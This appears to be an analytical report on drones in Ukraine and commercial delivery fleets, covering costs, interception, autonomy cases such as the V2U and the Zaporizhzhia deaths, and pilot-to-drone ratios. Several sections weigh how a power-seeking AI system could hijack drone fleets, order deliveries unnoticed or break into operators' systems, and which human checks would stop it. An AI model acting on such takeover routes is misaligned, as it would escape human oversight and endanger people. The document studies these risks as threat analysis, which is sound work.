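Nets and metal screens stop a drone just short of its target, even if nobody has seen it coming. Soldiers also shoot at drones with shotguns. These simple defences help explain why attackers need 10 to 15 drones for one protected vehicle.

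Ukraine increasingly uses drones to shoot down long-range drones. During the raid of 13–14 May, it brought down or suppressed 1,473 of 1,567 incoming drones, and interceptor drones accounted for about 30% of the attack drones shot down, according to an adviser to the defence minister. One interceptor model destroyed more than 300. Each interceptor of this model costs about $2,300, so 15 of them cost less than Russia spends on one Shahed.

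This reverses the usual problem for defenders. RUSI notes that a missile able to stop a ballistic missile may cost as much as 100 Shaheds. But the advantage depends on the type of drone attacking. A $2,300 interceptor costs more than six times as much as a $350 FPV drone, and jet-powered drones can outrun many interceptors. Kryzhanivska reports that in August Ukraine was testing a faster interceptor, while Russia had fitted some drones with equipment that jams interceptors. The drone's target also matters, since spending $100,000 to stop a $35,000 drone is well worth it if that saves a power station.

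Official tallies of interceptions probably miss most of the small drones that fail. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces also neutralised more than 43,000 tactical drones that month. At its planned rate, Russia would make about 600,000 FPV drones a month, and the tally would cover only 7% of them. Many of the others presumably broke, lost their signal or found nothing to hit.

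Defenders also get better at stopping a weapon as they gain experience with it. According to RUSI, the success rate of the guided rockets that Ukraine received in 2022 fell from close to 70% that year to about 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often to 8% in 2025. These rockets are not cheap drones, but they show how far a success rate can fall when the same defenders face the same weapon for three years. Ukraine could raise the rate again by using good intelligence and a mixture of weapons, but this approach took time and ruled out many targets.

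### The people behind each drone

An FPV drone usually needs a skilled pilot's full attention while it flies. Other people fly spotter drones to look for targets. Technicians, drivers, instructors and factory workers support them, and neither army seems to have published a count of everyone involved. Molloy reports that Ukraine has created new military occupations for flying and supporting particular types of drone, and a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed machines.

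Each drone in the air needs at least one person and probably several, but a pilot who loses a drone can fly another an hour later, so each drone used up takes far less than one full-time worker. If Ukraine used 8.5 million FPV drones in a year and each pilot flew ten a day, it would need about 2,300 pilots on duty at any time, before allowing for rest, training and casualties. Making that many drones would take about 4,700 full-time factory workers for every hour of work that goes into each drone, assuming 1,800 working hours a year.

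Cheaper machines can therefore require more people. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* compares FPV drones with a military model that costs about $41,000. Under its pessimistic assumptions, disabling 450 armoured vehicles would take about 3,200 FPV drones or 1,000 of the military model. The FPV drones would cost less than a tenth as much, but people would have to deliver, prepare and fly three times as many. The inputs are estimates, and the article concludes that large numbers of drones make up for low success rates only where supplies and pilots are plentiful.

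Russia has run short of drone pilots before running short of drones. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia recruited only 16% of the operators it wanted over four months. He is hardly neutral, but his explanation is plausible: educated young Russians fear that the army would send them into infantry assaults instead. Software that could fly well would remove this bottleneck. Kryzhanivska writes that human operators still control the overwhelming majority of missions.

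Ukraine has used machines to make up for a shortage of soldiers. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that front-line units often have only 50–60% of their intended strength, and that in some places no more than 12 fighters hold 5–10 kilometres of front. Drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery cover the gaps. The figure of 12 excludes the crews and suppliers further back.

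Ground robots take over some of the most dangerous jobs, such as carrying supplies along exposed roads or staying in a position under fire. They replace the driver or sentry, but someone still has to load them and usually steer them. In August, Ukrainian forces began testing wheeled robots armed with rifles in combat. The project had gone from idea to prototype in under six months and used ordinary rifles to keep costs down. These robots can keep watch and shoot, which makes it harder for enemy soldiers to walk into a position. Repairing the position, searching a cellar or dealing with civilians would need far more dexterity and judgement.

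### Parts, cables and satellites

Most of the cable for fibre-optic drones comes from China, and the two armies often buy from the same suppliers. A 50-kilometre spool used to cost about $300 and now costs about $2,500. The increase hurt Russia more because it relied more on these drones. Russia could once afford to lose them in large numbers, but they are now much less expendable because the spool alone costs seven times as much as a cheap radio-controlled drone.

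Both countries also import other drone parts. *Drone Saturation*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Russian-made Shahed drones use Western electronics and essential Chinese components. Ukraine has been replacing Chinese drones and parts with its own, which Molloy says has made its supply more secure. But it is easier to replace an imported drone than to replace every chip, motor and magnet inside it. Much of the money for Ukraine's drones also comes from abroad. Powers reports that the European Union paid Ukraine €1.2 billion for drones and missiles in a single instalment in October.

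Dependence on satellite internet was even more concentrated. Russian forces had used Starlink, run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, until they lost almost all access to it. Rob Lee, a specialist on the Russian military, told the Kyiv Independent that the loss was game changing, because Starlink is cheap, fast and nearly impossible to jam, and Russia has no equivalent. This was a common-cause failure on the scale of an army, since a decision outside Russia's control made many of its drones and pilots less useful at the same time.

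### Damage, blocked roads and territory

Drones have done great economic damage without soldiers nearby. By the end of August 2026, Russian petrol production had fallen to about 80,000 tonnes a day, while domestic demand was 115,000, according to Reuters figures that Militarnyi cites. Several regions brought back limits on fuel sales. Kryzhanivska reports that Russian attacks had destroyed about 90% of Ukraine's modern warehouses by then, although Russia uses missiles as well as drones.

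Drones can also stop movement while hitting few targets. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian soldier said in July 2025 that Russian drones were striking two or three vehicles a day on a road near Pokrovsk, forcing troops to bring in supplies on foot. Most of the effect came from drivers staying off the road. Firsov describes a similar effect on the Russian side, where assault groups have shrunk from 30–50 soldiers to between two and four.

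Russian FPV pilots have also hunted civilians in southern Ukraine, so often that the practice is known as a "human safari". A United Nations inquiry found that it amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity. These attacks give some support to Choussat's claim that drones could keep a city's residents indoors, though Russia has an army nearby to supply the pilots.

Taking territory has been much harder, and Firsov says only infantry can do it. The Latvian intelligence service concluded that drones make a strategic breakthrough less likely for either side. According to another RUSI paper, Russia is struggling to turn its more precise strikes into decisive advances. Ukraine's defence minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in February that Russia could not keep advancing if it lost more than 200 soldiers per square kilometre. In April, by Ukrainian counts, it gained 141 square kilometres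 and lost 35,203 soldiers killed or seriously wounded, about 250 per square kilometre. Drones had inflicted extremely heavy losses, but Russia still made some advances because it kept sending people.

The war also tests whether drones can coerce an enemy. CSIS describes Russia's Shahed campaign as an attempt to punish Ukraine until it negotiates on Russian terms, and Zelensky hopes that longer-range strikes will put similar pressure on Russia. Each side has launched thousands of drones a month, but neither has yet forced the other to accept its terms. A single town might give in sooner, because states with armies, allies and air defences are unusually hard to coerce.

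### What an AI would have to do without

Ukraine awarded about $41 million in drone contracts per day in the first half of 2026, and an AI system buying its own drones could not spend nearly that much unnoticed. Taking over an existing fleet would be quicker, but it would be difficult with most of Ukraine's FPV drones. A crew has to prepare each one and a pilot has to fly it, so they are not connected to a network and ready to launch on command. A fleet that charged, launched and steered itself would need fewer people, and an intruder could take control of more of its operation.

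Drones might suffer lower loss rates than in Ukraine if they attacked a country at peace, where most places have no jammers, interceptors or trained gun crews. In the first days of the invasion, Russian air defenders had orders to treat everything in the air as friendly, and Ukrainian drones and aircraft struck Russian columns. RUSI says the defenders adapted quickly and Ukrainian aircraft losses rose immediately. An AI might have a similar early advantage, but it would then have to keep redesigning its drones and replacing its losses, as Ukraine has, without the factories and crews that do that work for Ukraine.

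## How much drones in Ukraine decide for themselves

Most drones in Ukraine still attack targets that a person has chosen. Software often steers the last part of the flight, and a few Russian drones appear to pick targets with no person involved. Reports tend not to distinguish these cases clearly, partly because the Ukrainian military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably, as CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* points out.

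### From launch to damage assessment

| Part of the mission | Usual practice in late 2026 | Furthest reported use of software |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Crews prepare each drone and decide when to send it | Some drones can take off and land by themselves |
| Navigation | Pilots steer most FPV drones, and software follows a planned route on long-range ones | Several types find their way by camera when satellite signals fail |
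| Search | People watch video, sometimes with software marking possible targets | A few Russian types search by themselves |
| Choice of target | A person chooses | Limited Russian use in combat, and Ukrainian trials |
| Final approach | A pilot or terminal guidance | Terminal guidance is in large-scale use on FPV and mid-range drones |
| Coordination | People coordinate, using radio and shared digital maps | Small experiments, and one Russian type that may fly in coordinated groups |
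| Damage assessment | People check, usually with video from another drone | No clear case of a drone doing this alone |

A drone can navigate by comparing camera images of the ground below with stored pictures. American cruise missiles did this in the 1980s, according to the Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian autonomous weapons. The equipment is now small and cheap enough for expendable drones.

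Software has made much less progress in choosing targets. Until recently, both armies' only large-scale use of machine vision was to lock onto targets an operator had already chosen, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from September, says that AI still can't fully replace the operator.

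In December 2024, dozens of Ukrainian ground robots and FPV drones attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without any infantry. Human operators steered the machines remotely and coordinated with each other. When CSIS described the operation in March 2025, drones that communicate and adapt together existed only in small experiments.

Damage assessment gets harder as drones become more independent, because a drone with no link to its operator can't show what it hit. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told New Scientist about an attack near Bakhmut two years ago by ten drones with no connection to anyone. He said people had to fly other drones to the area afterward to see what the attack had hit, and found that it had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* notes that Kokhanovskyy's account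 is the only evidence that fully autonomous drones have killed soldiers.

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets. But Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets on their own, according to Fedorov, the former defence minister. Meduza had found no reports of deaths from those tests by late August.

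### Why jamming moved the software on board

A drone's radio link tends to fail near the target, where the pilot needs it most, because defenders place jammers around what they want to protect and hills or buildings can block the signal. Terminal guidance keeps the drone on course to the chosen target even if the pilot loses the video feed. Similarly, the jamming of satellite navigation signals encouraged both sides to navigate by camera.

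Russia has another reason to go beyond terminal guidance. Without a satellite network such as Starlink or a chain of relays, its operators can't view a distant drone's camera feed, so they can only send the drone to a place they already know. Molfar argues that a drone that finds its own targets could attack moving ones far behind the front without any link to an operator.

Onboard software also reduces the skill a pilot needs. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

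Terminal guidance spread quickly once it worked. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. According to the website Trench Art, large-scale use of terminal guidance began in 2025 on FPV drones and in 2026 on mid-range fixed-wing drones. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, credits the mid-range drones with helping to wreck Russian supply lines. Neither army seems to have published what share of its drones now have terminal guidance.

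### How much terminal guidance improves the hit rate

CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation, including guidance over the last stretch, raises drones' success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Crews can then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. For the parcel company, an increase in the success rate from 15% to 75% would cut the number of drones needed for a 95% chance of at least one delivery from 19 to three, if failures were independent.

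The estimate comes from a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The study did not make a controlled comparison of guided and unguided drones against the same targets, and crews may use the two kinds on different targets. The manufacturers also want to sell their software. According to the study, Ukrainian forces expect a guided strike to land within a "reasonable radius", which is easier than hitting a particular point on a vehicle. The study puts the improvement at three to four times, although its figures imply 3.5 to eight times.

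Ukraine's rough national rate in June 2026 was one hit for every three or four FPV drones, which suggests that either guidance helps less than the interviews indicate or many drones still lack it. If guided drones succeeded 75% of the time and unguided ones 15%, only about 17–31% of the drones would have had guidance. If the true share is higher, the improvement from guidance must be smaller.

Claims about interceptor drones are harder to assess. UNITED24 Media reports success rates "as high as 95%" with AI assistance, but that figure is a maximum, and the outlet doesn't explain how it was measured. Recognizing a target is also easier for an interceptor than for most attack drones, because there are few other objects in the sky to confuse with it.

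### The V2U

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the V2U, a strike drone that Russian forces were using on the Sumy front in north-eastern Ukraine. The agency said the drone's main feature was that it could search for and select targets by itself (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) adds that the V2U may navigate by comparing its camera's view with stored images, and that some Ukrainian long-range drones reportedly do the same.

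*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2U drones found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets, but no equipment for an operator to control the drones. The drones also kept flying through jamming, and seemed to choose their own targets and coordinate in groups by sight. The study as a whole draws on Russian documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers.

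UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that operators can also fly the V2U manually, which conflicts with the finding that it has no control equipment. The two accounts may describe different versions of the drone. A suitable computer makes autonomy possible, but Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says that the drone's real ability depends on how well its developers trained the software.

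OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that V2U drones have attacked groups of people, including at markets. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so it is weak evidence by itself. If the summary is right, the software either could not distinguish shoppers from soldiers or was not programmed to.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

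The evidence is better for another Russian drone, the Molniya. On 1 July 2026 BlackSeaNews reported that a Molniya with no control antenna had struck a site in Ukraine. Five days later, about six Molniyas flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia without sending radio signals. One exploded near the station and killed three people.

Investigators found terrain images in the drone's computer and code showing what kinds of object its developers had trained it to recognise. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Russian operators had chosen the petrol station, and the software was supposed to pick out a propane tank there but failed to steer the drone around a nearby building. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

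The code is more convincing than a missing antenna, because a drone that flew to fixed coordinates could also lack one. But the evidence still comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and the published article does not show the one that killed the three people.

The attack also shows that "choosing a target" can refer to tasks of very different difficulty. A person had already decided which petrol station to attack, so the software only had to find one kind of object in a small area. Searching a city for something worth attacking would be much harder.

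### The attack on Kyiv

On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs in daylight with 29 jet-powered drones, killing nine people and injuring 47. The drones damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, said Ukrainian jamming had blocked satellite navigation and radio control. The drones had to rely on their own guidance and were attacking "anywhere", according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026).

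Beskrestnov's evidence was mainly the scattered pattern of damage, which has more than one explanation. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be* (Stanovych, 2026) describes drones that lose their intended target and then hit whatever is nearby. A drone could do that without recognising anything, or it could be looking for certain kinds of building and often misidentifying them. To tell which happened, investigators would need readable software from the wreckage, like that recovered in Zaporizhzhia.

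Kryzhanivska cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted 60–65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. Luzghin believes Russia is using the city to calibrate camera guidance and judging the results from videos that residents post online. Those videos would show what the drones hit, which the drones can't report themselves. Daylight attacks fit this theory because cameras work better by day, whereas the drones are otherwise more effective at night. But Luzghin is inferring Russia's intentions from its behaviour, and the attacks could also be meant to frighten people during working hours.

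Jamming may have protected particular sites in Kyiv, but it did not protect the city as a whole. Beskrestnov said jamming cannot bring down a Shahed or direct one to a safer area.

### Where people still judge better

Recognising a truck is easier than telling which side it belongs to. The two armies use many similar vehicles, so identifying one may depend on which road it came from or what a nearby unit has just reported. Whether to attack it may also depend on whether the people beside it are surrendering. Automated air defences have mistaken friendly forces for enemy ones. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, described on the 80,000 Hours podcast incidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile systems fired on their own side.

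CSIS reports that bad weather and fast-moving or camouflaged targets also cause problems for the software, and that developers have to keep retraining it as the enemy changes its methods. But the software can also recognise some decoys and camouflage that deceive people, according to CSIS. A person's main advantage may be the ability to ask why an object is there. For example, an experienced pilot might be suspicious of a tank left in the open, even if a vision model identifies it as a clear target.

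Requiring a person to approve each attack does not guarantee careful judgement. Molfar cites research by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, which found that operators may trust the software's suggestions too much, especially when they receive many and have little time to check each one. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that human approval is an illusion for this reason. This is a reason not to rely on hurried approval, but a person with time and independent information may still improve the decision.

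People also disagree about whether removing the operator would make attacks safer for civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons with no human involvement, while some experts think such weapons are safer, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026). Better aim might make them safer by reducing misses, but it wouldn't protect civilians when the software chooses the wrong target.

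### Whether mistakes matter to the attacker

Choussat argued that limits like these matter little to an attacker who does not care who gets hurt. Molfar makes a similar point about Russia, saying that large numbers of drones would fully make up for even a 25% error rate. That is nearly right if each error only wastes a drone, because four drones would then achieve as much as three that made no errors. The attack on Kyiv also supports Choussat's argument, because Russia's drones killed nine people and damaged a wide range of buildings, whatever Russia meant to hit.

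The argument is weaker when the attacker needs to hit a specific target. A drone that hits an opera house instead of a power station leaves the power station undamaged, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia never reached its tank. Molfar's calculation also depends on the drones' errors being independent, but one kind of decoy or a change in the weather might cause errors in every drone that day. Near the front, even an attacker that cares little about civilians has to avoid hitting its own troops.

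A poor ability to tell targets apart is a particular problem when drones are used for coercion. Drones that hit a city more or less at random can't spare the households that give in, so people have less reason to give in.

### Small vision models and general ones

The AI that steers these drones is very different from the general models that write software or operate robots in laboratory tests. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that the models can run on cheap chips and developers can update them quickly. Bondar describes Russia's approach similarly, as narrow machine learning rather than a breakthrough in advanced AI. In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) argues that Russia became a leader in military uses of machine learning while falling behind in general models.

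A vision model of this kind can mark the tanks in a picture and keep one of them in view. It has no plan for the next day and can't order more drones or negotiate with anyone. The war therefore provides little evidence about whether an AI system would try to gain power, or could organise a campaign. But it shows that steering a cheap machine to its target no longer requires a pilot for the whole flight, or a very capable AI. A general model with its own aims could use the same small programs, much as it could use a ready-made flight controller.

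Russian developers also adapt freely available language models from Western and Chinese companies for government and military use. These models could be more useful in a headquarters than on a drone. Scharre argues that the most dramatic change will come in how an army makes decisions and passes them on (command and control), rather than in the drones themselves. Armies divide into squads, platoons and companies largely because one person can't direct 10,000 others. Software might direct 10,000 drones at once and change the plan as events unfold. Scharre notes that the drones in Ukraine mostly don't cooperate, and that 10,000 drones would be much less effective searching independently than working together.

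The value of coordination depends on how many drones arrive. Suppose ten parcel drones each pick one of ten doorsteps at random. If all ten arrive, about 6.5 doorsteps get a parcel on average, because some drones choose the same one. If a dispatcher instead gives each drone a different doorstep, all ten doorsteps get a parcel.

| Chance that each drone arrives | Doorsteps reached if drones choose at random | Doorsteps reached if a dispatcher assigns them |
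|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 6.5 | 10.0 |

At a 20% success rate, coordination adds very little, so an army would gain more by improving its drones' guidance. Coordination becomes much more useful once most drones succeed. The example leaves out some benefits of real swarms, such as arriving from several directions at once or sending a replacement when one drone fails.

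A dispatcher can assign targets at known locations before launch, but drones pursuing moving targets would have to coordinate in flight. That usually requires communication, and if jamming cut it off, the drones would have to rely on the small programs on board. A general model could help more before and after the flight by planning routes, combining reports, judging damage and deciding what to send next. CSIS says AI already does 99% of the work in some intelligence analysis of sound and text.

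Scharre expects cooperative swarms to develop over several decades. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years. Both could be right, because thousands of drones could each choose targets without working together.

Faster coordination would also make mistakes harder to stop. Scharre compares the danger to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse before people can intervene. Stock exchanges can suspend trading, but two armies have no equivalent. He also doubts that AI systems would handle a deliberately vague order as well as a human officer would, for example an order to defend themselves without starting a war. General models are better suited to interpreting such an order than a program that only recognises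 tanks, but an army would have little chance to test how well they do it before a real crisis.

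## Delivery drones and sidewalk robots in commercial use

Delivery companies use drones and sidewalk robots that have no hands. These machines operate in peacetime, when satellite signals work and nobody shoots at them. The companies' fleets show how much such machines can do in good conditions and how much work people still do around them.

Zipline, a Californian company that began by flying blood and vaccines to clinics in Rwanda and Ghana, has made more drone deliveries than either Wing or Amazon. Starship Technologies, which runs six-wheeled sidewalk robots, has made about four times as many as Zipline. The companies reported the totals in the table themselves. Most of the drone figures come from DroneXL's *Drone Delivery Tracker* (2026), and Starship's total comes from its *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026).

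| Company | Deliveries reported | Load limit | How the goods leave the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipline | More than 2.5 million | 3.6 kg | A steerable pod lowers them from about 90 metres |
| Wing | More than 1 million | About 1 kg | A tether lowers them |
| Amazon | "Hundreds of thousands" in 2026 | 2.3 kg | The drone drops them from about 4 metres |
| Starship | More than 10 million | About 9 kg | The customer opens a locked lid |

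Wing's drones deliver up to 10 kilometres away, according to *Wing Drone Delivery* (Raju, 2026). Zipline (2026) says its newer drones serve homes within 16 kilometres and its older planes reach clinics up to 116 kilometres away.

Amazon's drone delivery figures are hard to reconcile. An Amazon vice president said in August that the company had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages by drone in 2026, according to Sataua (2026), in *Amazon, Uber, DoorDash, and Walmart are taking the delivery wars*. On the same day, Amazon cited just over 70,000 flights, without giving a period. If both figures cover 2026, flights carried an average of about three packages or more. Even the drone total for the year so far is a small fraction of the nearly 20 million packages Amazon delivers in the United States each day.

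Public cost figures for drones are scarce, but Starship says its robots deliver for $3–4 less than a courier. In June it said it was close to getting the cost of a delivery below £1 (Stenlund, 2026, *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor*). Starship was seeking supermarket contracts at the time, so it had a reason to present its costs favourably.

Accident records are also incomplete. DroneXL tracks crashes, parachute landings and other unplanned landings in the United States. It lists nine incidents for Amazon in one place and seven in another, two for Zipline, and none for Wing, though its search for Wing incidents is unfinished. It warns against using these counts to calculate accident rates. Zipline reports no injuries in 2.3 million flights. If that is right, the true rate is probably below about 1.3 injuries per million flights. Despite these gaps, delivery drones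 clearly come back far more reliably than drones in Ukraine.

### From the kitchen to the lawn

Scientific American's *Drone delivery has reached America's backyards* describes how Zipline's newer system collects an order, such as a burrito bowl for someone near Dallas. A restaurant worker cooks and packs the food, puts it in a drawer at the bottom of a pylon, and types in a code to call a drone. The drawer checks the package's size and weight. When the drone arrives, it lowers a pod on a cable, arms on the pylon guide the cable into place, and the pod picks up the package.

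The drone then flies to the customer's home, hovers and lowers the pod again. The pod has its own propellers and cameras, so it can steer to a spot about the size of a lounge chair. Doors in its base open, the food falls about an inch, and the customer carries it indoors. To recharge, the drone flies under any free dock and rises until a fin on its back plugs in.

People still do the manual work at both ends of the trip. Staff in two control centres oversee all of Zipline's US flights, and other workers build and repair the drones. If a drone comes down by parachute, someone has to collect it.

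Zipline's older system needed more ground staff, who packed each order and changed the plane's battery between flights. A slingshot launched the plane, and a line caught it in mid-air when it returned. The plane dropped packages by parachute into an area about the size of two parking spaces, which suits a clinic but not most back gardens. The newer drones need less human work because the docks charge them and the pylons hold packages for the pods to pick up. Standard plates similarly make samples easier for robotic arms to pick up in automated laboratories.

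Starship's robots rely on people to handle the goods. Someone loads the robot at a shop or restaurant, and the customer unlocks the lid with an app and takes out the order. According to *Starship technologies delivery robots college campuses*, a copy of a 2021 article from The Verge, the robots could climb kerbs but not stairs.

These designs work less well when nobody can come out to meet the machine. DoorDash told Fortune that human couriers still handle the vast majority of its orders, including large ones and those that require navigating an apartment building. Drones can also drop packages in the wrong place. In August, an Amazon drone dropped a Texas woman's package into her swimming pool.

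Drone delivery depends on people wanting it. A restaurant packs the food because it gets paid, and the customer brings it in because they are hungry. An AI system using the same drones against people's wishes could still send them somewhere, which may be enough to cause disruption. But it would lose the people who pack and collect the deliveries, and without their help the drones aren't useful for anything else.

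### One pilot and a hundred drones

Regulators limit how many drones one pilot may oversee at once. The limits in the table come from *20 Drones, 1 Pilot* (Crosby, 2023), two certificates from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the companies' presentations.

| Date | Operator and setting | Drones per pilot |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Matternet, United States | 20 |
| May 2025 | Wing, closed US site | 50 |
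| November 2025 | Zipline, US test sites with observers | 10 |
| May 2026 | Wing, US air carrier rules | 32 |
| May 2026 | Wing, Australia | 50 |
| May 2026 | Wing, US small-drone rules | 100 |
| May 2026 | Zipline, United States | 100 |

The highest limit in the table rose from 20 to 100 in a little over three years. But the limits also depend on the rules and the site, so they don't only measure how good the software is. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Zipline allowed only 10 drones per pilot and required trained observers to watch the surrounding airspace. Its *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing allowed 50, but only where the company could keep the public out.

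A pilot in charge of 100 drones can't fly each one, and mainly deals with exceptions. A Wing drone takes about 12 minutes to fly 10 kilometres and back at its normal speed. A pilot with 100 drones making such trips continuously would oversee about 520 flights an hour, leaving roughly seven seconds for each. Wing says individual flights do not need human interaction, because the system plans routes, checks its own condition and flags problems.

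In Ukraine, an FPV drone usually takes a pilot's full attention. A delivery drone needs less, in large part because it flies to a known address and can usually rely on its satellite signal and radio link. The delivery fleets therefore support the claim that software can steer many cheap machines at once in peacetime, but they provide little evidence of what would happen if someone jammed them.

The limits also cover only pilots, not mechanics, packers or the people who install docks, so a fleet with one pilot per hundred drones may still employ many people per drone.

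Starship says its robots operate without active human supervision. Sacra, an investment research company, says they run autonomously more than 99% of the time, with remote staff helping when necessary. If all 3,000 Starship robots were out at once, fewer than 30 would need help at any moment, on average. But Jaimin (2026) points out in *The Salary Hiding Inside the Robot* that neither Starship nor its competitor Serve Robotics discloses how often staff step in. On the worst days, the number needing help could also be far above average, because snow or a network failure could leave hundreds of robots stuck at once.

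### Why a working robot spread slowly

The journalist Timothy B. Lee visited Starship's delivery robot service at George Mason University about six years ago and concluded that such robots would soon be everywhere, because they seemed to work well and he didn't think they needed a major breakthrough. In the Asterisk debate, Lee says the company has grown a lot but its robots are still not everywhere. He isn't sure why, but he suspects that making them reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, that they needed human maintenance, and that margins were thin.

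Starship had 1,115 robots in 2021 and more than 3,000 in April 2026, an increase of about 24% a year. That is healthy growth for a company, but too slow to make its robots common on sidewalks worldwide.

The robots also seem to make few deliveries each. Starship reports about 200 million road crossings over 10 million deliveries, or 20 crossings per delivery. Its fleet now makes 125,000 crossings a day, which suggests about 6,250 daily deliveries, or roughly two per robot. If each delivery saves $3–4, each robot saves only about $6–8 a day, which supports Lee's point about thin margins. His point about maintenance is harder to check because Starship does not appear to publish repair rates.

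Slow growth was not due to a general lack of demand. In Finland, more than 800 Starship robots carry about a fifth of all grocery deliveries, according to Food On Demand. At that rate, about 4,000 robots could carry them all, if the remaining orders were equally easy to deliver. A factory could easily build that many. It is harder to find places where the shops, streets, customers and laws all suit the robots.

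Those conditions do not transfer easily. In June 2026 Starship left its US university campuses, where about 1,200 of its robots worked, to focus on delivering groceries and hot food in cities. Its chief executive, Ahti Heinla, told Food On Demand that the company could reuse the robots in the new business but not the operating model, because campuses are seasonal and city grocery delivery runs all year. Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) reports that other companies quickly moved in to replace Starship, so campuses were evidently still worth serving.

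Laws and residents can also slow the spread of delivery robots. Starship began work in the English town of Milton Keynes in 2018, but new laws did not offer the prospect of using pavements across the country until 2026. In Sheffield, people pulled the flags off Starship's robots, covered them in graffiti and blocked them with traffic cones, according to *Uklonjeni roboti za dostavu nakon završetka pilot-projekta* (2026). Starship later ended the trial there, but said vandalism had nothing to do with the decision.

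Thin profits and slow legislation would matter less to an AI system that ignored profit and the law. But it would still have to repair its machines, and a traffic cone would still stop them. Lee's example is therefore most relevant to self-sufficiency, which requires machines to keep working for years. Slow commercial growth also limits near-term disruption because it leaves fewer machines for an intruder to take over.

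Drone delivery was slow to start too. In 2013 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, predicted that it could arrive within four or five years. It has sped up recently. Zipline took until April 2024 to make its first million deliveries, and less than two more years to make its second million. In May 2026 it was making a delivery every 30 seconds, and by August one every 20. Uber and Zipline now want to reach a million deliveries a day by the end of 2029. That is about 230 times Zipline's August rate, so deliveries would have to double roughly every five months. They grew about that fast from May to August, but three months of rounded figures are weak evidence about growth over the next three years.

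### Ordering a delivery and getting permission to fly

A customer can order a robot delivery without speaking to anyone. At the University of California, Los Angeles, students chose their food in an app and dropped a pin on a map. An AI agent with an account and a way to pay could order the same way, and the shop might never learn that the customer was an AI.

An AI agent that orders a delivery has very little control over the machine. It can choose an item the shop sells and an address the company serves, but the company's software picks the route. Staff see the order before they pack it, and the company knows which account paid and where its machine is. The company can reject an address, cancel an order, close the account, or ground the fleet in bad weather. To direct the drones itself, an AI would need to break into the company's systems or run its own fleet.

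To operate legally in the United States, a drone delivery company needs certificates, exemptions and waivers from the FAA. Part 107, the general rule for small commercial drones, requires most drones to stay within sight of the pilot or an observer unless the operator has a waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. When the FAA let Zipline make some flights without observers, it attached 95 conditions, according to FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*.

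A proposed rule called Part 108 would replace this case-by-case system with standard requirements for low-altitude flights beyond the pilot's sight. The government missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final version. A law set another deadline of 7 December, and the rule was still under review on 3 December, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The main dispute is over a provision that would, in some places, make crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position yield to drones.

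Most drones in US airspace also have to broadcast an identifier, their position and the location of their control station or take-off point. Police can use this signal, called remote identification, to trace a drone to its registered owner. But the signal can't show whether a person or an AI gave the instructions, and someone who builds a drone illegally can leave out the transmitter.

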